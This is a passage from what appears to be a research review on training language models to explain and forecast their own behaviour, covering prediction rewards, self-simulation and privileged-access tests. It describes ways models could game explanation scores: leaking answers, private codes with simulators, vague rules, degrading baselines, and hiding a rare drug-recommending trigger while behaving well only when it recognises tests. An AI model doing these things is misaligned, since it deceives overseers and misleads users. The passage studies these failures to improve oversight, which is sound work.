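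*Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that training labels needn't be perfect. In its experiment with Qwen3-8B and planted hints, explanations followed the model's current behaviour when at least 70% of the training labels agreed with it. When 60% or fewer agreed, the explanations matched neither the current behaviour nor the original behaviour. Old labels may therefore do little harm as long as the model's answers stay mostly the same, but nobody knows how much the answers changed in Cheah and colleagues' experiment.

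Rewarding an explanation for mentioning a word also sets a low standard. In one example, the researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" into an answer option about giving directions in an organised fashion, and the model stopped choosing that option. A trained model's explanation was that the speaker wanted to be concise, without worrying about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the word had changed the answer, and a simulator might not have predicted the change from it.

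### Verbalization fine-tuning

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also taught models to admit the influence of cues, but without a prediction reward. In their method, verbalization fine-tuning, another model edits the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and the trained model learns to imitate the edited reasoning. They wanted to make later cheating visible. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two cues, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving wrong answers when these or five other cues pointed to them.

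The model learned to follow the cues almost every time, with or without the fine-tuning. For the five other cues, 88% of an ordinary model's responses followed the cue without saying so, compared with 6% of the fine-tuned model's. The rate was highest, at 99%, for a version that had first learned to ignore cues. The fine-tuned model admitted following a cue more often, with the rate rising from 8% to 43% before the reinforcement learning and to 94% after it.

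The last figure is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a model that always follows the cue can be right by always admitting it. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model was more selective and avoided false admissions in 97% of cases where the cue made no difference. Hase and Potts later compared the two methods on gpt-oss-120b. Their method raised the G-mean by 27 points, and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. The comparison may favour their method, because they ran it themselves on the kind of test their method trains for. But their method also checks each rewrite with a simulator and trains the model to avoid bad examples, and both could plausibly help.

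These methods teach a model to report what influenced its answer, but they don't require the answer to depend on the written reasoning. *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) trains for that dependence. The method corrupts a step in the model's reasoning, for example by swapping a plus for a minus, and penalises the model if its answer stays the same. On school maths problems, the share of correct answers that changed after such a corruption rose from 22% to 85%. A model trained this way would follow its written reasoning more closely, but could still leave out that a professor's opinion had influenced its answer.

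### Use by AI companies

It is unclear whether any company has trained a released model with a prediction reward. The experiments described here all used openly available models, and companies don't disclose every reward they use in training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training with a similar purpose, but the reward depends on whether a confession is judged honest, not on whether it helps anyone predict what the model will do. Anthropic has published Karvonen and colleagues' work on its alignment research blog, but the models trained in that study were versions of Qwen, not Anthropic's Claude.

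## Training a model to forecast its own answers directly

A developer can also ask the model itself for the forecast instead of using the simulator. Suppose a model answers B to a question that includes a professor's opinion. The developer asks, "If the professor's opinion were removed, would your answer change?", then runs the model again without the opinion and trains it to give the forecast that matches the result. Some experiments also train the model to predict the new answer.

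The model is usually trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates correct replies and gets no separate reward. This still works like rewarding accurate predictions, because the standard training loss amounts to a logarithmic score, as explained earlier.

The disadvantage is that the model answers only what someone thought to ask. A reader who doesn't suspect that the professor's remark affected the answer won't find out that it did, and one who does can rerun the question without the remark. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the task therefore has no direct use. They use it to measure how much a model can learn about its own behaviour. They hope that methods which work here will also help with questions that can't be settled by rerunning the model, such as whether it behaved well because it suspected a test.

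### Finding behaviour to ask about

Most experiments of this kind use planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues wanted questions about behaviour that arises without any planting, so they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
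2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out something unexpected.
3. Have an AI agent make 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, rerunning the model after each one to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge model check how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position had mattered more than its fame.

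A full investigation costs about $1 to $2. It produces a written explanation, which may be partly wrong, and a set of measurements that don't depend on the agent's judgement. The researchers turn the measurements into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Under the thresholds given earlier, a claim is true if the edit shifts the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it shifts it by at most 15. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because each describes an edit the agent thought was worth trying.

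Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer "yes" or "no" to such claims about their own responses. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, half of them true. Claude Opus investigated the smaller model, so some of that model's improvement might come from copying a stronger model. To avoid this problem, they had the larger model investigate itself.

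### Results on new questions

Both models became much better at judging claims from investigations they had not trained on. They also improved on prompts from PETRI, an automated tool that tests models in risky situations, although the training data included no PETRI prompts. On every set of claims, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversation and question. When the researchers restored the claims their quality filters had removed, the trained models did slightly better than Opus, mostly on claims where the cause of the behaviour was vague.

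The training also helped the model predict the effect of planted hints, which the training had not included. In one test, users gave their opinion of who was at fault in a story from Reddit. In the other, exam questions came with hints like those of Hase and Potts. The first figure in each table cell is how often the model said its answer would change when it did change, and the second is how often it said so when the answer stayed the same.

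| Model and hint | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always predicted that its answer would change, and the large one almost never did. After training, the small model could distinguish users' opinions that would change its answer from those that wouldn't, but it still often predicted a change when an exam hint would not cause one. The large model still predicted changes too rarely, though its probabilities ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no replies suggest.

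This is broader transfer than Hase and Potts found when they trained on cues and tested on general questions. It may be easier to transfer from varied examples to a narrow test than the reverse. The results are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge because Opus, which had no training on either model's behaviour, did about as well by reading the conversation.

### Training on full explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models on explanations in words. These would be more useful because they could include a cause that the reader had not considered. When asked "why did you do that?", the model had to list the causes of its behaviour, the experiment that supported each cause, and the hypotheses that the experiments had ruled out.

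When asked why it had given a hinted answer, the larger model became better at citing the hint only when the hint had mattered. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Opus. The smaller model did not improve. It learned to cite the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82% of those where it had not.

The researchers then gave the explanations to five simulators, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, and had them judge the same true and false claims. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any of them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific predictions about what would change the behaviour that were often wrong. Weak simulators probably benefited anyway because their own forecasts were poor, while strong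 ones probably replaced good forecasts with bad ones.

A developer who used a weak simulator to score explanations could therefore reward text that misleads a more capable reader. One result suggests that the training taught something true. When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones did. But the same pipeline had produced both the training data and this test, and Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

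### A test for privileged access

A model that forecasts its own behaviour well might have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural data can't use. Or it might have learned general patterns from the training examples that an outsider could learn equally well, such as that a professor's opinion changes answers to hard questions more often than answers to easy ones.

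The standard test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). It trains one model to forecast its own behaviour, then trains a second model to forecast the first model's behaviour from the same examples. If the first model forecasts itself better than the second model does, it must be using something that the examples don't contain. Repeating the test with the models' roles swapped guards against one model just being the better forecaster.

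Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their answer, because a model could respond to "What would you say?" by just answering the question. For example, they asked what the second character of the model's reply would be if it had to name the next animal in a sequence, or whether its next number would be odd or even. The models had to respond without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers trained them on about 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested them on six others.

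Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). More data would probably not have made GPT-4o as good as Llama at predicting Llama, since GPT-4o's accuracy on that task levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

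The self-trained models' forecasts also reflected how likely each answer was. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, a calibrated forecast gives "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. The training examples included only the most likely answer, not these probabilities, but on this task self-training still reduced the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its real frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Cross-training reduced it only to 21.3. For some other properties, such as whether Llama would choose the more wealth-seeking option, self-training had no clear advantage in calibration.

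Binder and colleagues then changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Models had no advantage in forecasting their own behaviour on the questions closest to the ones in this field. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage in forecasting whether a user's stated opinion would sway a model. Models mostly failed to forecast anything about their long responses, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive.

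These exceptions explain why later papers describe the study in opposite ways, each correct about part of it. Karvonen and colleagues cite it for finding no privileged access with hints, while Mayne and colleagues cite it for the idea that models have privileged self-knowledge.

### Conflicting results with edits and hints

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same test on their own claims, using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself and, separately, on as many about the other. The cross-trained model did as well as the self-trained one in both directions, so there was no sign of privileged access.

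They also tested whether information from inside a model would help another model judge claims about it. Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma-3-27B with and without three tools that read activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The tools did not improve its AUROC, which was 0.814 without them and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. One tool described the activations in English, but its output identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. The causal information may be missing from the activations, or the tools may not extract it.

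Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found the opposite with almost the same pair of models. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what it would change to. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen did so 8.9% of the time.

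They found a similar advantage in two tasks about a model's internal workings. In one, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and had the trained models predict the effect on its output. Qwen's predictions about itself were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's predictions about Qwen. In the other, models described the kind of text, such as "city names", that activates a particular pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen's.

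The internal tasks are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers insert activations from one model directly into the model that explains them, and a different model may have trouble reading them because its own activations encode information differently. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9 when it started with a random translation between the two sets of activations, and 74.1 with one the researchers had trained beforehand. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, as good as Llama-3.1-8B's description of itself. Similarity to the model under study seems to help, and every model is most similar to itself. This objection doesn't apply to the hint task, where both models see only text.

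A model that describes another's activations may also just be drawing on its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that models could answer many questions from earlier tests of this kind without being given the activations. On one set of questions, Llama averaged 64% with or without them. A correct description therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had access to anything internal, so researchers need to compare it with a model given only the text.

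Mayne and colleagues applied a version of the test to ordinary explanations, with no training. Simulators gained slightly more from a model's own explanation than from one that another model wrote for the same answer. Having its earlier reasoning in view may explain this advantage for a model that reasons before answering, but not for the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason first and still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points. This test is less demanding than Binder and colleagues', because the outside models had not trained on the other model's behaviour. An outside model trained on thousands of Gemma's answers might have explained them as well as Gemma did.

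### Explanations that follow the model's current behaviour

As in Cheah and colleagues' experiment, the labels describe the original model, so they can become outdated as training changes the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the original model as the one to explain, but users will want to know about the model they are using.

*Introspective Coupling* tests whether a trained model describes its own current behaviour or that of the original model. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed part of the prompt, using the original model's results as the correct answers. They also penalised changes in its ordinary answers during training. The penalty reduced these changes, but the original and trained models still behaved differently on some questions.

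On those questions, the trained model's explanations mostly matched its new behaviour, although all of its labels came from the old version. This happened in three tasks:

- With hints on exam questions, the explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of the cases where the two versions differed.
- With Reddit stories in the first or third person, where a model may judge the storyteller more kindly in the first person, the figure was 82%.
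- With requests that the model might refuse, depending on whether the user was, say, a fiction writer, it was 63%.

Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and the result reversed, so that its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Even a penalty with a weight of 0.005 relative to the main training loss restored the effect.

The researchers think the important condition is that the labels agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. Their main evidence is the earlier experiment in which explanations stopped following current behaviour when the share of correct labels fell from 70% to 60%. In that experiment, they updated the labels continually and made the incorrect ones wrong at random.

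The 70% figure is unlikely to be a general threshold. The researchers replaced all of Qwen's labels with ones describing Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of questions. The explanations still fitted Qwen's current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, and Qwen had not started to behave like Llama. Labels from another model may do less damage than random errors because they are sensible answers to the same questions. The researchers also report evidence against their hypothesis from a test of different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, so other conditions probably matter too.

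To look for a reason inside the model, the researchers took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one run into the other at many points, and at each point measured how far this moved the model's answer and how far it moved the model's statement about whether the answer would change. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanation relies on much of the same computation as the answer. Some correlation is expected because both depend on the same question, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than the 0.89 alone.

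The effect also extended to behaviour the model acquired during the explanation training. The researchers taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions full of invented words, without giving it any explanations of those answers. It still correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answers 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen. A version without the nonsense training predicted these answers only at chance. If this holds more widely, a developer could train a model once to explain itself and still get accurate reports as other training changes its behaviour. So far the evidence comes from models that each trained on a single type of prompt edit.

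Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their Qwen3-8B model. It kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its forecasts. They suggest this is to be expected if the forecasts don't draw on privileged access, since a model that relies on general patterns gains little from staying close to the version of the model that the labels describe. The penalty may still be useful, because a developer could add self-explanation training at the end of training without changing how the finished product behaves.

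### Why the results might differ

Karvonen and colleagues offer two guesses about why they found no privileged access where Li and colleagues did. The effect may appear with some models and tasks but not others. Or a varied set of questions may require more data, because a model must learn the general habits of the model it is forecasting before private information can give it an advantage. Li and colleagues' work on internal patterns counts slightly against the second guess, though the task was narrow. Llama's advantage there was especially large when data was scarce. With less than 1% of the training data, Llama reached 71% of its final score and Qwen reached 35% of its own.

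The length of the answer could be another reason. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model forecasts itself by self-simulation, in which it computes the answer it would give and identifies the relevant property before writing anything. This is feasible for a word or a letter but much harder for a film review. CHIVE's claims mostly concern features of long responses, such as an error in the explanation of a 50-line program.

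Self-simulation would explain Li and colleagues' result well. Suppose a model nearly always follows hints. To forecast how its answer would change if the hint "A" were removed, it only needs to answer the question without the hint. If it gets A, its answer won't change, and if it gets C, its answer will change to C. To make the same forecast for Qwen, Llama would have to guess Qwen's answer to the question without the hint. If the model were partly re-answering the question, we would also expect the shared computation described in *Introspective Coupling*.

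Short answers don't fully explain the self-trained model's advantage, because Binder and colleagues' test with users' opinions also involved short answers and found no advantage. Their models only had to say yes or no, while Li and colleagues' also had to name the new answer, which may have pushed the model to work it out. Binder and colleagues' outside forecaster, GPT-4o, was also much stronger than Li and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, and might have learned enough general patterns to make up for being a different model from the one it was predicting.

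If self-simulation is the mechanism, a model could forecast its answers very well without identifying what caused them. It could predict that it would answer C without the hint by simulating its response, much as a person can find out what they would answer by trying the question. A score based only on forecasts can't show whether the model understands why the hint mattered, and the forecasts wouldn't give a reader a reason that applies to other cases.

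Even if the self-trained model has a clear advantage, it may not be introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in how they tend to generalise, and that these differences alone could make a model better at predicting itself. One way to check this is to compare a model with a close relative, as Li and colleagues did for internal patterns. The existing comparisons for hints and prompt edits use models from different families, and the questions and the form of the reply also differ, so it isn't possible to tell which of these differences matters.

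## Ways to earn the score without informing the reader

An explanation can earn a high prediction reward and still tell a person very little. Researchers encountered some of the ways this can happen when they first tried to train on such a reward. There is little direct evidence of others so far, but the scoring formulas would reward a model for learning them.

### Giving away the answer

Label leakage means that an explanation gives the answer away. In one example from Hase and colleagues, a model has to identify what marathon runners are prone to when they push themselves too hard. It answers "exhaustion" and explains, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A simulator could use this sentence to pick the right option without seeing the question.

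In 2020, Hase and colleagues proposed a measure that corrects for this, called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). The simulator forecasts the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if it is enough for a correct forecast by itself. The researchers then calculate how much adding the explanation to the question improves accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and give the two groups equal weight:

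LAS = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations) + ½ × (gain from non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the other 10 mislead the simulator and lower its accuracy by 10 points. The ordinary average gain is 35 points, but LAS is 15.

The researchers did not regard leakage as a fault in itself, because good explanations often reveal the answer. They estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% of the time on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. But adjusting for leakage made a large difference. One model's explanations let the simulator predict 93.7% of its SNLI answers, yet their LAS was −15.8 because the few that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator. Explanations by people had an LAS of 4.3 on SNLI and 14.7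 on the common-sense questions, compared with 6.7 and 10.3 for those from the best method.

The simulator was T5, a small language model, so the researchers checked it against people in two studies. In the first, three of them took the simulator's place for 600 examples. They mostly agreed with T5 about which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53), but T5 missed about a fifth of the leaks they found. They agreed less about which explanations helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that turned T5's forecast from wrong to right, only 50 did the same for a person. The others often made no such difference because the person could already guess the answer from the question.

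In the second study, crowd workers used a five-point scale to rate how well explanations for 400 examples supported the model's answer. The ratings had no clear relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Explanations that did so received ratings 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when the researchers held the simulator's other forecasts constant. The effect is modest, but it means that rewarding approval would probably encourage leakage too.

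When Hase and colleagues trained explanations with reinforcement learning, the reward, including the penalty for leakage, was

0.8 × P(answer | question and explanation) − 0.2 × P(answer | explanation alone)

where P is the probability the simulator gives to the model's actual answer. This penalty was weak. An explanation that gives the answer away completely makes both probabilities 1 and earns 0.60. Now take one that reveals nothing by itself, so that the simulator can only guess among three options, but raises its confidence to 0.8 when it also sees the question. This earns 0.57, so leaking still pays better.

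With this unstable method, LAS on the common-sense questions fell from −1.3 to −9.2 for one of the two models. The more stable method reduced leakage, in one case from 86% to 75% of explanations, but it significantly improved LAS only once, from −15.8 to −10.1 on SNLI. That improvement may have been luck. The original training, which didn't reward the model for helping the simulator, produced higher scores of −5.6 and −4.7 when the researchers repeated it with two other random seeds.

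Two years later, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, objected that the adjustment can fail when most explanations leak the answer. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score, which makes it noisy. The leaking explanations also still get credit for giving the answer away, since LAS only limits them to half of the total. They tested this on a version of SNLI with pictures, generating some explanations from the picture, the sentence and the answer, and others from the answer alone. Explanations of the second kind can't contain any information about the particular case beyond a hint at the answer, but they got a higher LAS (0.068 against 0.047).

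They instead questioned the model itself. If a model accepts that a picture shows a dog barking at a girl, and explains that a dog is an animal, it should also accept that the picture shows an animal barking at a girl. On this measure, the full explanations scored 0.126 and those generated from the answer alone scored −0.245.

*RORA* (2024) still uses a simulator, but identifies the words likely to reveal the answer and trains the simulator not to rely on them. Leakage remains a problem in newer tests, some of which replace category names with anonymous labels so that the simulator can't rely on prior knowledge of the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that in this setting, just naming the category the model predicted beat every explanation method tested.

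The best remedy is to test explanations on altered questions, as most recent experiments do. The simulator then gets the model's original answer even for its baseline forecast, so repeating that answer in the explanation doesn't raise the score. A model could still leak its answers to the altered questions if it can predict them. "I say yes for eagles and robins and no for penguins" would score very well on a question about penguins, but a reader would have to guess the model's answer for emus. Developers can discourage this by varying the questions so that the model can't predict them.

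### Codes that only the simulator understands

Hase and colleagues trained their simulator together with the model that wrote the explanations. Two models trained together may develop private conventions that help the simulator but that nobody else would understand. For example, explanations might come to start with "clearly" when the model would keep its answer and "overall" when it would change it. The simulator would learn what each word signals, but a person reading the explanations would not know that the choice of word meant anything.

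There is little evidence about how often this happens with explanations. Hase and colleagues warned that their training might widen the gap between how models and people understand the same text, as earlier researchers had found with models trained together to describe images. They had already seen such a gap without this kind of joint training. The T5 simulator was better than people at predicting models' answers, and people were better at predicting other people's, by 12.8 percentage points on average. But the simulator had trained on many examples of the answers and explanations and the people had no practice, so this isn't evidence of a code.

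The obvious remedy is not to train the simulator. Hase and Potts prompt an existing model to make the forecasts and never update it, so it can't learn a new code. An explanation can then improve the forecasts only through word meanings the simulator has already learned. A developer could also have a third model reword each explanation before the simulator reads it, which would remove most signals that depend on word choice.

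### Explanations that suit one simulator

Training can fit explanations to a simulator's quirks even if the simulator never changes. Suppose a simulator tends to predict a change of answer whenever an explanation mentions a person. Training would then favour mentioning a person whenever the answer is going to change, whether or not that person influenced the change. Unlike a private convention, this only requires the explaining model to learn.

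Scores depend on the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa as the simulator, the LAS of explanations written by people fell from 4.3 to −1.1, moving from above one of the automatic methods to slightly below it. The margins of error were wide, so the change in order may be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same trained explanations helped weak simulators and misled strong ones.

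A developer can detect this problem by testing the explanations on a simulator that wasn't used in training, preferably a more capable one. Hase and Potts' training worked with either of two simulators, but each experiment used only one, so we don't know how much of the improvement would remain with a different simulator. Most of it probably would remain in their experiments with cues, because the trained model writes in plain English that it is following the cue.

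### Vague explanations

A vague explanation can earn a reward if the judge only checks whether the response is compatible with it. "I consider the context of each request", for example, is compatible with almost any response. Such an explanation earns no gain when a simulator has to forecast the response, because it doesn't help with the forecast.

Pres and colleagues used judges of this kind for their rules about requests, and models often ended up reporting the same principle, "be safe", for everything. They had first asked the judges how likely each response was under the stated rule, but the probabilities varied too little to be useful for training, and it was hard to stop the judges from assessing whether the response was good. The researchers call the switch to checking compliance their biggest limitation.

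A specific rule can also be uninformative if it is about the wrong topic. In one case, the trained model had to describe how it handles requests about human control over AI. It said that it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or causing physical harm. It then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. All eight judges accepted this as compliant, although their instructions were to reject any rule that was irrelevant to the request. The rule has some value, because a reader might infer that the model refuses only extreme requests and grants the rest, but it doesn't cover human control over AI.

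Pres and colleagues reduced the problem in several ways. They asked for rules that state what the model will refuse, what it will do and under what conditions. They also gave the eight judges conflicting moral outlooks, on the theory that vague rules, unlike precise ones, would divide them. But all eight were the same small model with different instructions, so they probably shared many blind spots. The researchers also stress that the test requests must fall on both sides of a rule. When they trained Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly everything, there were no refusals to test its rules against, so a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

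Where practical, the better remedy is to score a forecast and compare it with the baseline. A vague explanation will still score higher if the model's specific claims would mislead the simulator more often than they helped. In that case vagueness is also better for the reader, though stating the uncertainty explicitly would be better still.

### Making the baseline forecast worse

If the reward is the gain over the baseline forecast, a model can increase it by making its answers harder to predict without the explanation. One way is to keep the answer itself ambiguous and save the useful information for the explanation. Suppose a model assesses patients' heart disease risk, and compare two versions of it:

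| | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "high risk" or "low risk" | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 50% |
| Says "there is some risk" | 60% | 88% | 28 points | 70% |

The second version's gain is almost three times as large, even though it leaves its readers slightly worse off. Normalising reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. A model can also lower the baseline by behaving in ways the simulator wouldn't predict, and then explain that behaviour accurately.

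Nobody seems to have reported a model learning to do this deliberately. The closest evidence comes from Hase and Potts' training, described earlier, where putting too much weight on explanations that correct a wrong baseline forecast can have the side effect of making the model follow cues more often.

The best remedy is to stop the reward from influencing the answers. Hase and Potts restrict each answer to a single word or letter, which leaves little room for ambiguity. Developers can also penalise changes in the model's ordinary behaviour during training, as Karvonen and colleagues did. A developer who can't hold the answers fixed could base the reward on the prediction score with the explanation, instead of on how much the explanation improves that score, so that the model no longer benefits from a poor baseline. But the model could then raise its score by giving more predictable answers,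 such as the same answer to every question.

### Leaving out what is seldom tested

Suppose a model gives sensible medical advice, except that it recommends one company's drug whenever a question mentions a certain clinic. This happens in 1 input out of 10,000. When the model describes how it handles medical questions, it can mention the clinic or leave it out. If each forecast scores between 0 and 1, leaving it out costs at most 1 point on the inputs that mention the clinic and nothing on the others. The expected cost is therefore at most

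1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001

A very small disadvantage of mentioning the clinic would outweigh this benefit. If the extra sentence led the simulator to a wrong forecast on 1 ordinary question in 5,000, it would lower the score by 0.0002, and the model would score better by leaving it out.

The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but the result is similar. A simulator that has no information about the clinic, and always gives the behaviour its true 1-in-10,000 chance, scores about 0.0015 bits per question lower than one that predicts exactly when the behaviour will occur.

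The reward also can't penalise the omission until a test includes the clinic. The probability that n random tests all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including it at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

A set of 1,000 questions, the number Hase and Potts used in most of their training, would have slightly less than a 10% chance of including the rare behaviour. Even if it did, one bad forecast could easily look like noise. Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviours for this reason. They consider catching these behaviours critical for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

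If the developer suspects that the names of clinics matter and mentions this clinic in a tenth of the tests, the omission lowers the score by up to 0.1 instead of 0.0001. A set of 29 tests then has a 95% chance of mentioning the clinic at least once. This score no longer measures how well the explanation predicts ordinary behaviour, so the developer should measure that separately. Reweighting the training scores to match ordinary use would reduce the penalty to 0.0001 again.

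The difficulty is knowing what to target. Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline partly helps, because a trigger that occurs in 1 input out of 10,000 would probably appear in a few of the tens of thousands of prompts it examines. But the model that screens the responses would still have to flag the drug recommendation as odd, which is hard if the drug is a reasonable choice.

These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If it can tell which inputs are tests, it might recommend the drug only when it isn't being tested. Leaving the clinic out of the explanation would then not lower its score, and no number of tests would reveal the behaviour. Even if the model recognised only nine out of ten targeted tests and behaved normally in those, the developer would need about 300 tests instead of 29. Test questions should therefore look like ordinary use. A small edit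 to a real user's request is probably harder to recognise as a test than an exam question with a comment that marks one option as correct.

### What the remedies cost

Human readers give the most direct check on whether explanations inform people, but they are too slow to supply the training reward. Hase and colleagues needed 1,800 responses to cover 600 examples, less than 1% of their data. It is more realistic to run periodic audits, in which people who haven't seen the model's explanations before predict its behaviour with and without them. With 1,000 predictions in each condition, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about 3 percentage points. If the simulator's accuracy keeps rising during training while people's doesn't, the explanations are probably becoming better suited to the simulator than to people. Hong and Roth's results suggest that some difference between the two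 is normal even without training.

Using several simulators is much cheaper, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. Models from different companies are trained on similar text, so they may misread an explanation in the same way. If the developer averages the simulators' scores, the model being trained can still raise its reward by exploiting one simulator's quirk, as long as it doesn't mislead the others too badly. Basing the reward on the lowest score prevents this, but that score will usually come from the least capable simulator.

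A simulator that is kept out of training can't learn how a particular model uses words like "probably". But most human readers won't have learned this either, so an untrained simulator is still the safer choice if the explanations are for people. Replacing the simulator from time to time would also help, because a long training run against a single simulator gives the model more opportunity to find that simulator's quirks.

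Hidden questions make it harder for a model to prepare answers in advance, and they show whether it has learned more than a formula. Hase and Potts' improvement carried over to cues held back from training, but those cues were similar in kind to the training ones. A hidden set therefore needs to include unfamiliar kinds of question as well as unfamiliar examples. It can't be too unpredictable, though, because a short explanation can't cover everything a reader might ask.

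Length limits discourage a model from listing every possible influence in the hope that one is right. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which can inflate any score that only counts whether the true cause appears. A prediction reward already discourages false guesses if the simulator believes them, so the limit matters most for guesses that the simulator ignores but that waste a person's time. But a limit makes omission worse. When space is short, the model drops the sentence about the clinic first, because it adds at most 0.0001 to the score. A developer could avoid this by asking for rare but serious exceptions in a separate statement, with its own length limit and targeted tests.

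## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A strictly proper score favours honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event, and a self-explanation may well affect the behaviour it describes. For example, saying that it usually follows a professor's opinion might make a model follow professors more often. The explanation would then be accurate partly because the model gave it, and the reward would favour explanations that change behaviour to match them, as well as those that describe it accurately.

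### Self-fulfilling forecasts and fixed points

A forecast is self-fulfilling if making it causes it to be correct, and self-defeating if making it causes it to be incorrect. To study both, researchers use a function f, where f(r) is the true probability of the event after a forecast of r. A fixed point is a forecast for which f(r) = r, so it is still accurate once it has had its effect. (An accurate forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is a fixed point too, but it isn't self-fulfilling, because the sun would have risen anyway.)

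Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty in this setting because readers can rely on them. But there can be more than one fixed point. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper's function relating the published forecast to the probability of a run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper could publish any of these and be accurate, but the bank would much prefer 10%.

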